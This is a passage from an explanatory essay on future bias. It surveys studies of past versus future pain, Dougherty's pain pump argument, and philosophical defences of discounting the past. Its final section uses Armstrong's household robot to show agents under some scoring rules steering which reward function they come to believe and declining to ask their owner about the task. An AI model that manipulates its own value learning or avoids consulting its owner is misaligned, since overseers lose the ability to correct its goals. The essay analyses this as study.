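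If we assume that people add up equal events, we can turn these answers into limits on the past weight. The table includes answers from people who imagined having an operation themselves in another of Wheeler's studies, and an electric shock experiment from *Future bias in action* (Latham, Miller and colleagues, 2021).

| Past option | Future option | Majority preference | Implied past weight |
|---|---|---|---|
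| 4-hour operation | 2-hour operation | Past (61%) | Below 1/2 |
| 10 disliked meals | 1 disliked meal | Past (62.5%) | Below 1/10 |
| 100 extra shocks | 1 shock | Past (69%) | Below 1/100 |
| 2 pleasures | 1 pleasure | Future | Below 1/2 |
| 10 favourite meals | 1 favourite meal | Past (66%) | Above 1/10 |

No single past weight fits all these majorities, because the weight for pleasures would have to be above 1/10 and the weight for shocks below 1/100. The majority for past pain also doesn't shrink as the ratio rises from 2 to 100, which is odd because fewer people should accept a hundred past pains than two if each person had a fixed weight. The studies used different pains and people, so we can't compare the percentages exactly. The shock story also included at least 10,000 past shocks in either case, which may have made another hundred seem trivial.

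In her first study, Wheeler asked the same people to compare the two-hour operation tomorrow with longer and longer operations yesterday. Among those who had preferred the past operation when both lasted two hours, 61% still did when it lasted four hours, 47% at six hours and 31% at ten. The share stayed at 31% up to sixteen hours, the longest she offered. Those who switched to the future operation did so at 5.65 hours on average, which implies a past weight of about 0.35. An average weight for the whole group would therefore hide the difference between people who trade past pain against future pain and people who seem to disregard past pain.

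Other researchers have found a weaker bias. According to *Bias Towards the Future*, Lee, Hoerl and colleagues (2020) asked people whether they would rather be someone whose pain or pleasure was in the past or someone whose pain or pleasure was still to come. When the past event was larger, about half of the adults dropped the preference they had shown between equal events. Comparing two people's lives may encourage participants to think about each life as a whole, whereas the astronaut story puts them at a particular moment in one life.

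In another study, Wheeler asked different people the same question on three days of one week. They chose between a four-hour operation on Tuesday and a two-hour operation on Thursday.

| Day of the question | Prefer 4 hours on Tuesday | Prefer 2 hours on Thursday | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10% | 82% | 8% |
| Wednesday | 53% | 40% | 7% |
| Friday | 20% | 65% | 15% |

On Wednesday, the majority who preferred the longer operation was small enough to be chance, but the change from Monday's answers was not. With both operations ahead of them, people would choose the shorter one, scheduled for Thursday, and by Wednesday many would wish they had chosen the longer one. Caplin and Leahy's agents have the same kind of regret. On Friday, with both operations over, most people preferred the shorter one. This is evidence that people don't completely disregard past pain, since someone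 who gave it no weight would have been indifferent by then. But they may have cared about it only enough to break a tie.

### Prices and past money

Eugene Caruso, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2008) asked people to set fair pay for a session of boring data entry. Greene and colleagues report that participants awarded themselves 60% more for work still to come than for work already done. If pay were proportional to the weight people gave the boredom, past boredom would have about 0.63 times the weight of future boredom, much higher than the answers about disliked meals imply. But pay for future work may also need to be high enough to persuade someone to do it, which isn't necessary once the work is done. Pay could therefore differ even if people cared equally about past and future boredom.

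Wheeler also offered 173 people in Chicago between $1 and $6 to keep one hand in ice water for 90 seconds. Half of them first imagined how they would feel about it a week later. This didn't change how much money they wanted, though they might have accepted less if it had led them to adopt the view of a later self who cared less about the pain. The pain was always in the future when they set their price, so the study doesn't measure how much weight people give to past pain.

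Richard Yi, Kirstin Gatchalian and Warren Bickel (2006) asked people to choose between an amount of money received recently and another received longer ago. People discounted more distant past money in much the same way as more distant future money, and a hyperbolic curve fitted their choices better than a geometric one. Bickel and colleagues found the same shape in 2008 when they compared smokers with non-smokers.

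Hyperbolic weights on the past would make people change their minds about which of two past rewards was better. Suppose a reward $n$ days ago has weight $1/(1+n)$. On Wednesday, someone would rather receive 7 that day than have received 12 on Tuesday, because the 12 is now worth 6. On Thursday the rewards are worth 3.5 and 4, so she would rather have had the 12. This change doesn't show that she prefers future money to past money, because both rewards may be in the past. Past weights are also hard to test with money, since someone who received it earlier may still have it to spend.

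Latham and colleagues point out in *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases* that there are few studies of this kind. Others, including Molouki, Hardisty and Caruso (2019), have studied preferences between nearer and more distant past events. *Future bias in action* mentions work by Alex Holcombe and colleagues in which some people preferred their pleasures to be in the distant past and their pains in the recent past.

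### Oneself and other people

Philosophers including Derek Parfit have suggested that we are biased about our own pains but not about other people's. The pay study supports this, because participants recommended the same pay for a stranger's work whether it was past or future. Wheeler found that the bias was weaker for others but still present. When both operations lasted two hours, 65% of 150 people preferred a stranger to have had the operation yesterday, and 31% were indifferent.

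In a separate study, Wheeler asked 449 people to choose between a four-hour operation yesterday and a two-hour operation tomorrow. When choosing for themselves, 61% preferred the longer past operation, compared with 35% when choosing for a friend and 34% for a stranger. Differences in emotional connection did not account for the result, and participants said they felt about as connected to their friend as to themselves, but Wheeler suspects that the question about connection was confusing.

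Greene and colleagues found no such difference in their astronaut experiment. When the astronaut was a man called Freddie, 77% preferred him to have had ten disliked meals in the past, compared with 62.5% who preferred this for themselves. When the meals were his favourites, 65% preferred him to have had ten in the past. Participants knew more about Freddie's situation than about the stranger in the pay study, so they may have imagined themselves in his place. *Bias Towards the Future* suggests that people show more bias the more they adopt someone's point of view.

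### Does the bias shrink when people can affect the past?

One explanation for future bias is that people disregard the past because they can't affect it. Past rewards are usually the same whichever option people choose, so people can ignore them when deciding, and this shortcut may have become a habit of caring less about past events. If the habit depends on a person's beliefs, it should weaken when she believes she can affect the past, whereas a habit fixed by evolution should persist.

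*Future bias in action* tests this with a story about aliens who have given someone so many electric shocks that she has lost count, though she will suffer no lasting harm. In one version, she has either had 10,000 shocks and will get one more, or has had a larger number and will get no more. In the other version, she chooses whether to accept the final shock. An alien then travels back in time to report her choice, and she will have had fewer past shocks if she accepts. The larger number is 10,001 for some participants, so that the total is the same either way, and 10,100 for others.

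Half the participants said what they would hope for or choose, and half said which option was better. The table gives the share who favoured having no future shock.

| Question | Equal totals, can't affect past | Equal totals, can affect past | 99 more shocks in total, can't affect past | 99 more shocks in total, can affect past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would you hope for or choose? | 76% | 60% | 69% | 60% |
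| Which is better? | 84% | 65% | 66% | 40% |

Overall, the bias fell clearly when participants could affect the past, from 5.07 to 4.25 on a seven-point scale. But most people still said they would refuse one shock even if accepting it would spare them a hundred in the past. These results fit neither the philosopher Dale Dorsey's prediction that the power to affect the past would make little difference, nor Antti Kauppinen's claim that people are neutral between past and future when they actively choose.

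The columns with unequal totals are the better test, because someone who gives past and future equal weight has no reason to accept or refuse the shock when the totals are equal. In those columns, when participants could affect the past, the share who thought it better to avoid the future shock fell by 26 percentage points, but the share who would actually avoid it fell by only 9. Some participants may have seen a good reason to take the shock and still expected to refuse it.

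Some of the remaining bias may come from the story. Participants had to believe that a choice could change shocks they had already felt, and anyone who couldn't fully accept this had a reason to refuse the last shock. The researchers also excluded 719 of the 1,462 participants, mostly for failing a question about the story, so the results may not hold for people who found it harder to follow.

Control over the future can have the opposite effect. In *Capacity for Simulation and Mitigation Drives Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Time Biases*, Greene, Latham and colleagues (2021) propose that people prefer a bad event to be in the future when they think they can make it less bad. Their experiment supports a version of this proposal in which people follow a rule of thumb.

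### Time, memory and emotion

Many philosophers have thought that we care less about the past because we believe that time passes, carrying past events away from us and bringing future ones closer. In *Belief in Robust Temporal Passage (Probably) Does Not Explain Future-Bias*, participants imagined discovering either that time passes or that it doesn't. They showed more future bias when they imagined that it passes, but their actual beliefs about time made no detectable difference. A later study also found no link between future bias and whether time seems to people to pass.

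Memory might explain some of the bias, since the pleasure or pain of remembering an event is part of a person's remaining reward. Lee, Hoerl and colleagues (2022) asked people to compare ten painful injections during a past illness with one still to come. If the illness had permanently erased their memories of that time, most preferred the ten past injections. If the memories would return, people were divided, and many who chose the single future injection said they didn't want to remember ten.

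*Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* reports a similar experiment in which people chose between ten past doses of a medicine and one future dose. First, 807 people imagined that the medicine tasted of the food they most liked or most disliked. With the disliked taste, 60% preferred the ten past doses if they would never remember them and 54% if they would, a difference that could be chance. When another 844 people imagined a taste that almost everyone finds unpleasant, the figures were 57% and 45%. When the doses were pleasant, people who would forget the past ones were no more likely to prefer the single future dose, even though forgetting pleasant doses makes them less valuable. Memory can therefore explain only part of the bias.

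People also tend to imagine future events with more emotion and attention than past ones. This could explain why the bias is stronger for pains, which usually provoke stronger feelings than pleasures. It also makes it hard to infer a past weight from these answers, because each reward contributes its weight multiplied by its expected size in the formula for $V_t$. Someone who underestimates how bad a past pain was will give the same answers as someone who knows how bad it was but cares less. Wheeler's first study provides some evidence that participants weren't simply misjudging size, since 87% of them thought the past and future operations would be equally painful.

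## How does learning about the past affect an agent that discounts it?

The operations in Wheeler's studies resemble a case from *Rationality and Time*, where Parfit asks whether it is irrational to care about when a pain occurs. A patient wakes up in a hospital that performs a safe but very painful operation. Patients have to stay awake for it, and the hospital then gives them a drug that makes them forget it. A nurse tells the patient that the operation either took ten hours yesterday or will take one hour later today. Parfit would be greatly relieved to learn that he had already had the ten-hour operation, and he expects most people would feel the same.

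The drug makes the comparison fair, because the patient can only imagine yesterday's pain, just as she can only imagine today's. Parfit also gives a version without the drug, in which the patient remembers being in pain yesterday but not for how long. Either she had five hours of pain and it is over, or she had two hours and has another hour to come. Parfit again prefers the larger total. If the patient adds up hours of equal pain with past weight $w$, she shares his preference in the first case when $w < 1/10$, and in the second when $5w < 2w+1$, which means $w < 1/3$.

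*On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* (Dougherty, 2011) extends the case over a week. On Monday, a patient learns that she will have either a four-hour operation on Tuesday or a two-hour operation on Thursday. After either one she will have amnesia for several days, but she can always see a calendar. Suppose the operations are equally likely, each hour of pain is a reward of $-1$, and the patient gives past pain a weight of $w$.

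On Monday her value is $-3$. If she learns that the operation will be on Tuesday, it falls to $-4$, so this is bad news. By Wednesday, Tuesday is in the past, and before she hears anything her value is

$$\tfrac12(-4w) + \tfrac12(-2) = -2w - 1.$$

If she now learns that she had the Tuesday operation, her value becomes $-4w$. The change is

$$-4w - (-2w-1) = 1 - 2w,$$

which is positive when $w$ is below 1/2. The threshold is the length of the future operation divided by the length of the past one. Here are her values if $w = 1/4$.

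| Day | Before any news | Learns it is Tuesday | Learns it is Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −3 | −4 | −2 |
| Wednesday | −1.5 | −1 | −2 |
| Friday | −0.75 | −1 | −0.5 |

Learning that she has the Tuesday operation is bad news on Monday, good news on Wednesday and bad news again on Friday. The fact and its probability are the same each time, but by Wednesday the weight on Tuesday's pain has dropped from 1 to 1/4. By Friday the weight on Thursday's pain has dropped too, so the Tuesday operation, which is longer, is again the worse one.

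Between Monday and Wednesday her value also rises from $-3$ to $-1.5$ without any news, because the two hours of pain she expected on Tuesday now count as half an hour. Her value on Wednesday evening is $-1$ whether she heard about the Tuesday operation on Monday or on Wednesday. But the news made her feel worse if she heard it on Monday and better if she heard it on Wednesday.

### The pain pump

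Dougherty argues that these reversals can harm the patient if she is risk averse, even though they look harmless because by Wednesday she can't choose whether she had an operation on Tuesday. He uses a strong sense of "risk averse": if she faces two equally likely outcomes, she will always accept some increase in her expected pain, however small, to narrow the gap between them.

He changes the operations so that the patient has some pain on Thursday in either case. In the early course, she has four hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday. In the late course, she has three hours on Thursday. The courses are equally likely, and she again has amnesia after any operation.

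On Monday, the early course is the worse outcome, with five hours of pain compared with three for the late course. A doctor offers her a pill that shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she has the early course and lengthens it by 31 minutes if she has the late one. With the pill, her total pain would be 4 hours 31 minutes for the early course and 3 hours 31 minutes for the late one. The gap shrinks from two hours to one, but her expected pain rises by one minute. Dougherty supposes that she is willing to accept the extra minute. If she isn't, he can choose a smaller increase.

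On Wednesday, if she disregards past pain, the late course is the worse outcome because she has three hours of pain still to come, compared with one in the early course. The doctor now offers her a pill that adds 30 minutes to Thursday's pain in the early course and removes 30 minutes in the late one. The pill reduces her risk by narrowing the gap between the two outcomes, and it leaves her expected pain unchanged.

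| Change in Thursday's pain, in minutes | Monday pill | Wednesday pill | Both pills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early course | −29 | +30 | +1 |
| Late course | +31 | −30 | +1 |

If she takes both pills, she is certain to suffer one more minute of pain and gain nothing. Dougherty calls her a pain pump, by analogy with a money pump. A money pump is a person whose preferences lead her to pay for a series of trades that returns her to where she began.

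The patient can know about both offers from the start and still take both pills. On Wednesday, if she refused the Monday pill, the new pill changes her future pain from 1 or 3 hours to 1½ or 2½. If she took the Monday pill, it changes her future pain from 31 minutes or 3 hours 31 minutes to about 1 or 3 hours. Either way, the gap between the two possible amounts shrinks by an hour without increasing her expected pain. On Monday, if she is going to refuse the Wednesday pill, the Monday pill narrows the gap from two hours to one. If she is going to take the Wednesday pill, her total will be 5½ or 2½ hours without the Monday pill, which narrows the gap from three hours to two. Each pill is therefore worth taking whatever she does about the other, although on both days she would rather take neither than both. Dougherty notes that her Monday and Wednesday selves are in a prisoner's dilemma, a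 game in which each player does best by making a choice that leaves both worse off if they both make it.

We can check this with a particular kind of risk aversion. Suppose the patient's disutility from $x$ hours of pain is $e^{0.5x}$, where $x$ includes past hours multiplied by their weight, and she wants to minimize her expected disutility.

| Pills taken | Monday | Wednesday, past weight 0 | Wednesday, past weight 1 |
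|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.33 | 3.07 | 8.33 |
| Monday pill only | 7.68 | 3.55 | 7.68 |
| Wednesday pill only | 9.57 | 2.80 | 9.57 |
| Both | 8.40 | 3.09 | 8.40 |

With a past weight of 0, she takes the Monday pill because 7.68 is lower than 8.33 and 8.40 is lower than 9.57. She takes the Wednesday pill because 2.80 is lower than 3.07 and 3.09 is lower than 3.55. With a past weight of 1, her view on Wednesday is the same as on Monday, so she takes the Monday pill and refuses the Wednesday one. Her expected pain is then one minute higher than with no pills, but she isn't certain to lose, because she saves 29 minutes if she has the early course.

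She can lose even if she gives the past some weight. If her past weight is 1/2, both courses amount to three hours on Wednesday, so without the Monday pill she has no gamble to insure against. But if she took the Monday pill, the courses amount to about 2½ and 3½ hours, and she takes the Wednesday pill because it makes them equal again. If she foresees this on Monday, she sees that she is choosing between both pills and neither, and she refuses the first one. With these pills, foresight protects her when her past weight is between 3/8 and 5/8, but not when it is lower. Above 5/8, she refuses the Wednesday pill anyway. Someone could design a pump for any past weight below 1 by changing the operations and the pills.

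A risk-neutral patient refuses the Monday pill, because it adds a minute to her expected pain and she doesn't care about the gap. She is indifferent to the Wednesday pill if she doesn't know which course she is on. She might take it, but she would not face a certain loss.

The pump also fails if the patient learns on Wednesday which course she is on. On the early course she refuses the pill because it would only add 30 minutes of pain, and on the late course she takes it. If she took the Monday pill, she ends up with 4 hours 31 minutes of pain on the early course or 3 hours 1 minute on the late one. She makes these choices whatever her past weight, because once she knows what happened on Tuesday, Tuesday's pain is the same whether or not she takes the pill. Her past weight affects her choice only while she is unsure about the past and the same unknown fact determines both her past and future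 pain. The prospector with exponential utility left her claim for a similar reason when she hadn't seen her pay.

### What is to blame for the extra minute?

Dougherty concludes that either a rational person can be a pain pump, or there is something irrational about risk aversion, future bias or the combination of the two. He hesitantly blames future bias.

The patient might say that her preferences are fine and that her problem is being unable to commit in advance. If she could commit on Monday to refusing the Wednesday pill, she would avoid the certain loss. With the disutilities in the table, she would accept almost 11 minutes of extra pain to be able to do this. Dougherty replies that the same excuse would work for intransitive preferences. Someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry, strawberry to vanilla and vanilla to chocolate could also escape a money pump by committing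 in advance.

This reply works only if the money pump makes intransitive preferences irrational. Someone could object instead, for example, that a person with such preferences has no best choice among the three flavours even at a single moment. The patient always has a best choice, but it differs between Monday and Wednesday. People's preferences often change without anyone calling the change irrational, as when a liberal becomes a conservative in middle age. Dougherty answers that the new conservative no longer endorses her old views, while the patient endorses both sets of preferences throughout. On Monday the patient already thinks it will be appropriate to care less about Tuesday's pain by Wednesday. Dougherty concedes that this matters less if we think of a person's selves at different times as different agents, which is close to Hedden's view.

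The patient's risk aversion may itself be irrational. Dougherty finds this hard to accept, because buying fire insurance from a company that expects to profit would then seem irrational too. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* (2023) gives two reasons to doubt the comparison. The first, which it credits to Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan, is that each further dollar lost usually hurts more than the last, whereas every minute of pain in Dougherty's case is equally bad. The second is that a disaster may destroy a person's ability to earn, so insurance raises her expected wealth. The disutility $e^{0.5x}$ produces risk aversion by making each hour count for more than the one before. A patient who thinks every hour is equally bad would have to dislike risk for its own sake, which is harder to defend, though some philosophers do.

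Future bias and risk aversion could also be irrational only in combination, just as each of the three ice cream preferences is fine until someone has all of them. Dougherty finds this ad hoc. He argues that we can see what is wrong with intransitive preferences, but have no such sense that future bias and risk aversion don't belong together. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* replies that his own argument explains what is wrong with combining them, and is no harder to follow than a money pump. This seems right, since if the money pump can show that preferences are irrational only in combination, so can the pain pump. But someone who has both preferences and wants to avoid the combination still has to decide which to give up.

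The same paper tested how common the combination is by asking 100 philosophy students to imagine a version of the case. Of the 75 who passed the comprehension checks, 92% hoped at the start for the course with less total pain, 49% took the first pill, 45% took the second and 25% took both. There was no detectable link between the two pill choices. The paper concludes that about a quarter of the people it tested could be pain pumped. However, students who found the case confusing and picked at random would have made nearly the same pill choices. The second pill is also a poor test of future bias, because it appeals only to people who are also risk averse.

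Blaming future bias also has a difficult consequence. Dougherty says that a person without it would have to be indifferent between having root canal surgery in a minute's time and having already had it. He doubts that anyone could stay indifferent as the drill approached. But the only reasons he can find for preferring pain to be past are circular, such as "it would be over and done with". As a consolation, he adds, following Parfit, that people without future bias would be less troubled by approaching death, because they could look back on a good life with as much satisfaction as others get from looking forward to one.

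### Regret and exchange rates

Greene and Sullivan argue against future bias without relying on risk aversion. Kauppinen's *Agency, Experience, and Future Bias* recounts their example of Jack, who wins a meal at a fine restaurant and can have it on any night of the coming week, all equally good. Suppose the meal is worth 10 and Jack's past weight is 1/2. If he eats on Monday, then on Tuesday the meal is worth 5 to him, and he wishes he had booked Sunday, because a meal still to come would be worth 10. He will regret choosing any night but the last. Greene and Sullivan hold that fully informed people may rationally avoid an option they know they will regret. Jack may therefore keep putting the meal off, and if the offer never expires, he may never have it.

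When there is a last night, Jack loses nothing by delaying. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* also describes a version in which someone accepts a slightly smaller treat to have it last. But this doesn't always avoid regret. Suppose Jack gives up a meal worth 10 on Monday for one worth 9 on Sunday. Once both dates have passed, he values the meal he had at 4.5 and the one he gave up at 5, so he wishes he had eaten on Monday. He will regret either choice at some point, so a rule that lets him avoid regret can't help him choose between them. Only someone who completely disregards the past avoids regret by taking the smaller meal.

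It is also unclear why Jack should be guided by an expected regret from which he will learn nothing about the meal. Hedden rejects the principle that people should now prefer whatever they expect to prefer later. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* illustrates his objection with Annie, who can walk to a swamp or a headland and will be glad of whichever walk she takes. On this principle, she ought to prefer whichever walk she believes she will take. Greene and Sullivan need only the weaker claim that avoiding regret is permissible. But a future-biased person who doesn't mind this kind of regret has no reason to postpone her meals.

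Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, offers an argument about how people trade pleasures and pains for other goods. It depends on neither risk aversion nor a dislike of regret. His character Victoria has a past weight of 1/5 for pleasures and pains, but the value she puts on other things doesn't change with time.

In one example, she spends a free hour sunbathing instead of mowing the lawn. A tidy lawn is worth 15 to her, the hour of mowing itself is worth −10, and an hour of sunbathing is worth 10. Beforehand, mowing is worth $15-10=5$ overall and sunbathing 10. Once the hour has passed, she discounts what happened in it, so mowing would have been worth $15-2=13$ and sunbathing is worth 2. She then regrets her choice, although the afternoon went as she expected.

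In another example, she decides that five unpleasant hours of clearing rubbish from a riverbank is a fair sacrifice. When she has finished, the five hours count as only one, so she goes back to work. If she always works for as long as she thinks she still owes, she does another 4 hours, then 3.2, then 2.56, and her total approaches 25 hours. If her past weight were 0, she would owe five more hours every time and never finish. Then she goes to a restaurant that asks its guests to pay whatever the meal is worth to them. She would pay $50 before eating and $10 afterwards.

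Dougherty argues that Victoria should settle on one exchange rate between pleasure and money, because such trades must fit into a plan for her whole life that she can endorse at any time. His general argument has two premises. The first is that if someone is indifferent between a sum of money and a future pleasure, she ought to remain indifferent between them once the pleasure is past. The second is that if she is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, she ought to be indifferent between A and C. It follows that she ought to be indifferent between a future pleasure and an equal past one, which rules out future bias.

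A defender of future bias will reject the first premise. Dougherty accepts that this is reasonable if she is more confident in future bias than in the premise, and claims only that the argument should make her less confident. He supports the premise by saying that people use fixed exchange rates, but the pay study by Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson, which he cites, suggests that they don't.

The riverbank example also depends on how Victoria measures her sacrifice. If she wants to endure five hours of pain, as she judges it at the time, she has done so once the five hours are over, whatever she thinks of them later. She goes back to work only because she measures the sacrifice by how much she still minds it. So she could keep her future bias and choose a better measure of her sacrifice.

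### Defences of future bias

An obvious defence of caring less about the past is that people can't affect it. Parfit replies that people can't affect some future pains either. A prisoner who knows he will be tortured later today, whatever he does, is not comforted by the thought that he can't change this any more than he could change past torture. A defender might say that a general attitude can't fit every case, but this would explain why people have the bias without showing that it is right when the future is also fixed.

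Kauppinen proposes that someone who acts on how she values an outcome must keep valuing it that way unless she learns something new about it. If she never acts on how she values a pleasure or pain, she may value it differently once it is past. On this view, Jack can't reasonably regret on Tuesday the meal he chose on Monday. Victoria has to stand by her decision to sunbathe, and her five hours on the riverbank remain enough. But Parfit's patient didn't choose her operation, so she may be relieved that the longer one is over.

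To test this rule, Kauppinen imagines that the patient chooses between a four-hour operation on Tuesday and a two-hour operation on Thursday. She picks Thursday and wakes up on Wednesday. He thinks she might wish it were Friday already, but shouldn't wish she had chosen Tuesday. If a nurse then tells her that she has already had an operation because of a clerical error, she may be relieved, since what happened didn't depend on her choice.

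The rule would stop the pain pump. When the patient takes the Monday pill, she acts on a view of how bad Tuesday's pain is, so she has to keep that view on Wednesday and refuse the second pill. But the rule leaves little room for future bias. If she were offered only the Wednesday pill and took it because she gave Tuesday's pain no weight, the rule would require her to have given that pain no weight on Monday too, when it was still to come. So she can be future-biased only about things that none of her choices depend on.

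Critics might call the rule ad hoc, since it seems designed to fit both sides' intuitions. Kauppinen answers that the case against future bias rests on the trouble it causes when people act, so it gives no reason to condemn a preference that never leads to action. One objector found it odd that a patient who believes her mother chose the Thursday operation for her may wish her mother had chosen Tuesday, but has to stop wishing this if she finds out that she made the choice herself. Kauppinen doesn't find this odd, because people have to take responsibility for their own choices in a way they don't for other people's. That is a good reason for her not to complain about the decision, but less clearly a reason for her not to wish that the pain were over, even if that meant she had suffered more in total.

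Kauppinen thinks this kind of future bias needs no justification, any more than a taste for chocolate ice cream does. Karhu (2022), in *What Justifies Our Bias Toward the Future?*, tries to provide one. He starts by observing that people care about what lies ahead in their own lives, even if it is in the world's past. Someone about to travel back to the year 1350 and suffer there would dread it as much as pain tomorrow. So a defence of future bias has to explain why people should be more concerned for their later selves than for their earlier ones, but it doesn't have to show that time really passes.

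Karhu suggests that self-concern follows chains of cause and effect forwards but not backwards. Suppose someone learns that she will be vaporised tonight and that, by coincidence, an exact duplicate of her will appear in her bed. This seems almost as bad as dying. Suppose instead she learns that she is the duplicate and that the original was vaporised last night. This would be unsettling but much less bad, although the break between the two lives is the same. If self-concern runs only forwards, people have no self-interested reason to care about past pain, so their past weight should be 0. Karhu also allows a weaker version, in which people care about their past selves, but less than about their future ones.

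Karhu supports this with an argument that doesn't mention future bias. Surgeons divide a man's brain and transplant the halves into two bodies, and the two people who wake up, Lefty and Righty, both have his memories and character. Before the operation, the man has reason to care about each of them as he cares about himself. If self-concern worked equally in both directions, Lefty would have to care about the original man as he cares about himself, and so take on the man's interests, including his interest in Righty's future. Lefty would then have to care about Righty's coming pain about as much as his own, which seems absurd. Karhu concludes that self-concern must be stronger towards the future. But someone who is neutral about time could say that Lefty should care about the pains the man felt without taking on his concern for Righty, who is part of neither Lefty's past nor his future.

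An advantage of Karhu's account is that it explains why many philosophers are not future-biased about other people. Parfit imagines an exile who hears that his mother faces months of terrible pain before she dies, then learns that she has already suffered and died. Parfit doesn't think the exile would be relieved for her sake. Survey results on this are mixed, but Karhu adds a case that doesn't depend on such feelings. Amy had five hours of pain yesterday and will have five more tomorrow. Betty will have four hours today and five tomorrow. A single dose of a drug can spare one of them an hour of pain tomorrow. Karhu expects almost everyone to give it to Amy, who has more pain in total. But someone who wanted to help whoever was worse off, and counted other people's past pain at less than 4/5 of its full weight, would have to give it to Betty.

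Karhu sets aside the pain pump and similar arguments, and names Caspar Hare, Dale Dorsey, Christian Tarsney and Samuel Scheffler among those who have defended future bias against such arguments. His own defence doesn't protect a risk-averse patient from the pump. A past weight of 0 makes her take both pills, so anyone who accepts his view still has to blame the extra minute of pain on something other than that weight.

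### Is the preference open to rational assessment?

Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, thinks both sides are mistaken, because future bias is neither rational nor irrational. She argues that we can assess a person's preference as rational or irrational only if they could, at least in principle, imagine both options well enough to compare their value to them. Future bias fails this test, according to Phillips. To compare a great past holiday with a lesser future one, a person has to think of the first holiday as past, since that is why they prefer the other. To know how enjoyable it was for them, they also have to imagine it from the inside, as something happening now, but they can't imagine the same holiday as both past and present.

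Phillips considers three ways around this problem. The person could compare two whole lives, one with each holiday, but then neither holiday is past or future for her. She could keep to her actual standpoint, but from there she can't imagine having had a different past. Or she could imagine being at a moment after the great holiday. If she imagines only that moment, she is considering a faint memory instead of the holiday, and if she also imagines the holiday as it happens, she is comparing whole lives again.

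Her view would solve a problem that Parfit raised. Most people think it is irrational to choose a worse pain merely because it is further in the future, but not irrational to prefer a worse pain merely because it is past. The difference is hard to justify, since both preferences depend only on timing. If we can't rationally assess future bias, the two judgments don't conflict.

But a person may not need to imagine everything at once. She could first imagine the holiday from the inside to judge how good it was, and then decide how much to care about it now that it is over. Parfit's patient seems to do this when she imagines ten hours of pain and is relieved that they happened yesterday. The formula for $V_t$ also separates these two steps.

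Phillips argues that her objection doesn't apply to the preference for nearer rewards, because we can understand that preference through people's choices, without asking what they imagine. The pain pump suggests that we could sometimes understand future bias in the same way. If we know that a patient is risk averse and that she doesn't know which course she is on, her choice about the Wednesday pill is some evidence of how much weight she gives to Tuesday's pain.

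## What if the agent is still learning which reward function is correct?

An agent that is still learning which reward function is correct may know exactly what it did yesterday without knowing how good that was. When it learns which function is correct, the score of everything it has already done can change at once. If its actions affect what it learns, it can also raise the score of its past actions by choosing what to learn. The prospector couldn't do this, because her unseen pay was already in the bank and nothing she did on day 2 could change it.

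Stuart Armstrong illustrates this with a household robot that will specialise in either cooking or washing, but doesn't yet know which. It starts in a central square. The square to the north has two uncooked pizzas and the square to the south has a splash of mud, and the robot cooks or washes by entering the relevant square. The cooking function gives 1 for cooking both pizzas and nothing for washing, while the washing function gives 0.5 for cleaning the mud and nothing for cooking. Both subtract 0.05 for each turn the robot stays on. The robot switches itself off by walking into a wall, and that move has no penalty.

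At the start, the robot gives each reward function a probability of 1/2. Visiting a lever one square to the west makes the robot certain that washing is correct, and visiting a lever two squares to the east makes it certain that cooking is. If it visits both, the last one determines what it believes. This looks more like choosing a reward function than learning one, but a robot that asks a person for instructions is in the same position if it can influence the answer.

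### Four ways to score a history

Let $h_s$ be the history up to and including step $s$, and $h_T$ the complete history. $R(h_s)$ is the reward that the function $R$ gives for step $s$, and $\rho(R\mid h_T)$ is the probability that the agent gives to $R$ at the end. The value of a policy $\pi$ in Armstrong's formula is

$$V_t = E_\pi\Big[\sum_R \rho(R\mid h_T)\sum_{s=1}^{T} R(h_s)\,\Big|\, I_t\Big].$$

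For each possible complete history, the agent works out what it would believe at the end about which reward function is correct. It uses those final beliefs to score everything it has done since the first step, then averages the scores over the possible histories. Each score depends only on the complete history, so the agent is always maximising the expected value of the same quantity and is dynamically consistent.

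Armstrong compares this formula with three variants, each of which makes one change to it.

| Version | Steps that count | Beliefs that score them |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | All | Final beliefs |
| Future only | From now on | Final beliefs |
| Current beliefs | All | Beliefs held now |
| Beliefs on arrival | All | Beliefs held at each step |

A robot that uses the full-history version should cook the pizzas, return to the centre, go two squares east to the cooking lever and switch itself off. It ends up certain that the cooking function is correct, so the pizzas count for 1. The four turns subtract 0.2, leaving 0.8. Visiting the lever first would give 0.75, because the robot would need an extra turn to come back. Switching off straight after cooking would give only 0.45, because the robot would still be undecided between the functions.

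A robot that counts only future rewards starts with the same plan, since it has no past yet. But once it has cooked the pizzas and returned to the centre, it no longer counts them, and visiting the cooking lever would only raise their score. The mud is now its only source of reward, and cleaning it is worth more if the robot ends up believing that the washing reward function is correct. Its best plan is to clean the mud and visit the washing lever, in either order, which takes three turns and is worth 0.35.

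If the robot cleans the mud first, the mud is in the past too, so the robot has no reason to visit the lever and switches off. It finishes undecided, and the full-history score is $0.75-0.15=0.6$. If it visits the lever first, it then cleans the mud and finishes certain that washing is correct. The pizzas therefore add nothing to the score, which is $0.5-0.25=0.25$.

A future-only robot that foresees this change can protect its original aim by cleaning the mud first. It then visits the cooking lever, cooks the pizzas and switches off after seven turns, with a score of 0.65. Cleaning the mud adds nothing to its score, because it ends up believing that cooking is the correct task, but this precommitment removes its later self's reason to switch to washing. If it had left the mud, it would have gone to the washing lever after cooking and then cleaned the mud, for a final score of 0.05. It also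 has to visit the cooking lever before it cooks, because it wouldn't do so afterwards.

The current-beliefs version can also make the robot abandon its plan. Suppose each lever is in the same square as the matching job. At the start, the robot plans to do both jobs, which it values at 0.6. But when it cooks the pizzas, it also becomes certain that cooking is correct, so it sees no value in washing and switches off. This is worth 0.45 by its original beliefs, less than the 0.6 it expected from the plan, but 0.95 by its new ones.

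Such a robot also has no reason to find out what its task is. Suppose it has time for only one of two jobs, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The right job gives a reward of 1, the wrong job gives 0, and asking the owner subtracts 0.05. Asking and then obeying has an expected reward of 0.95, while guessing has an expected reward of 0.5. But if the robot scores both plans by its current beliefs, it values either job at 0.5 whatever the owner answers, so asking seems to lower its expected reward to 0.45.

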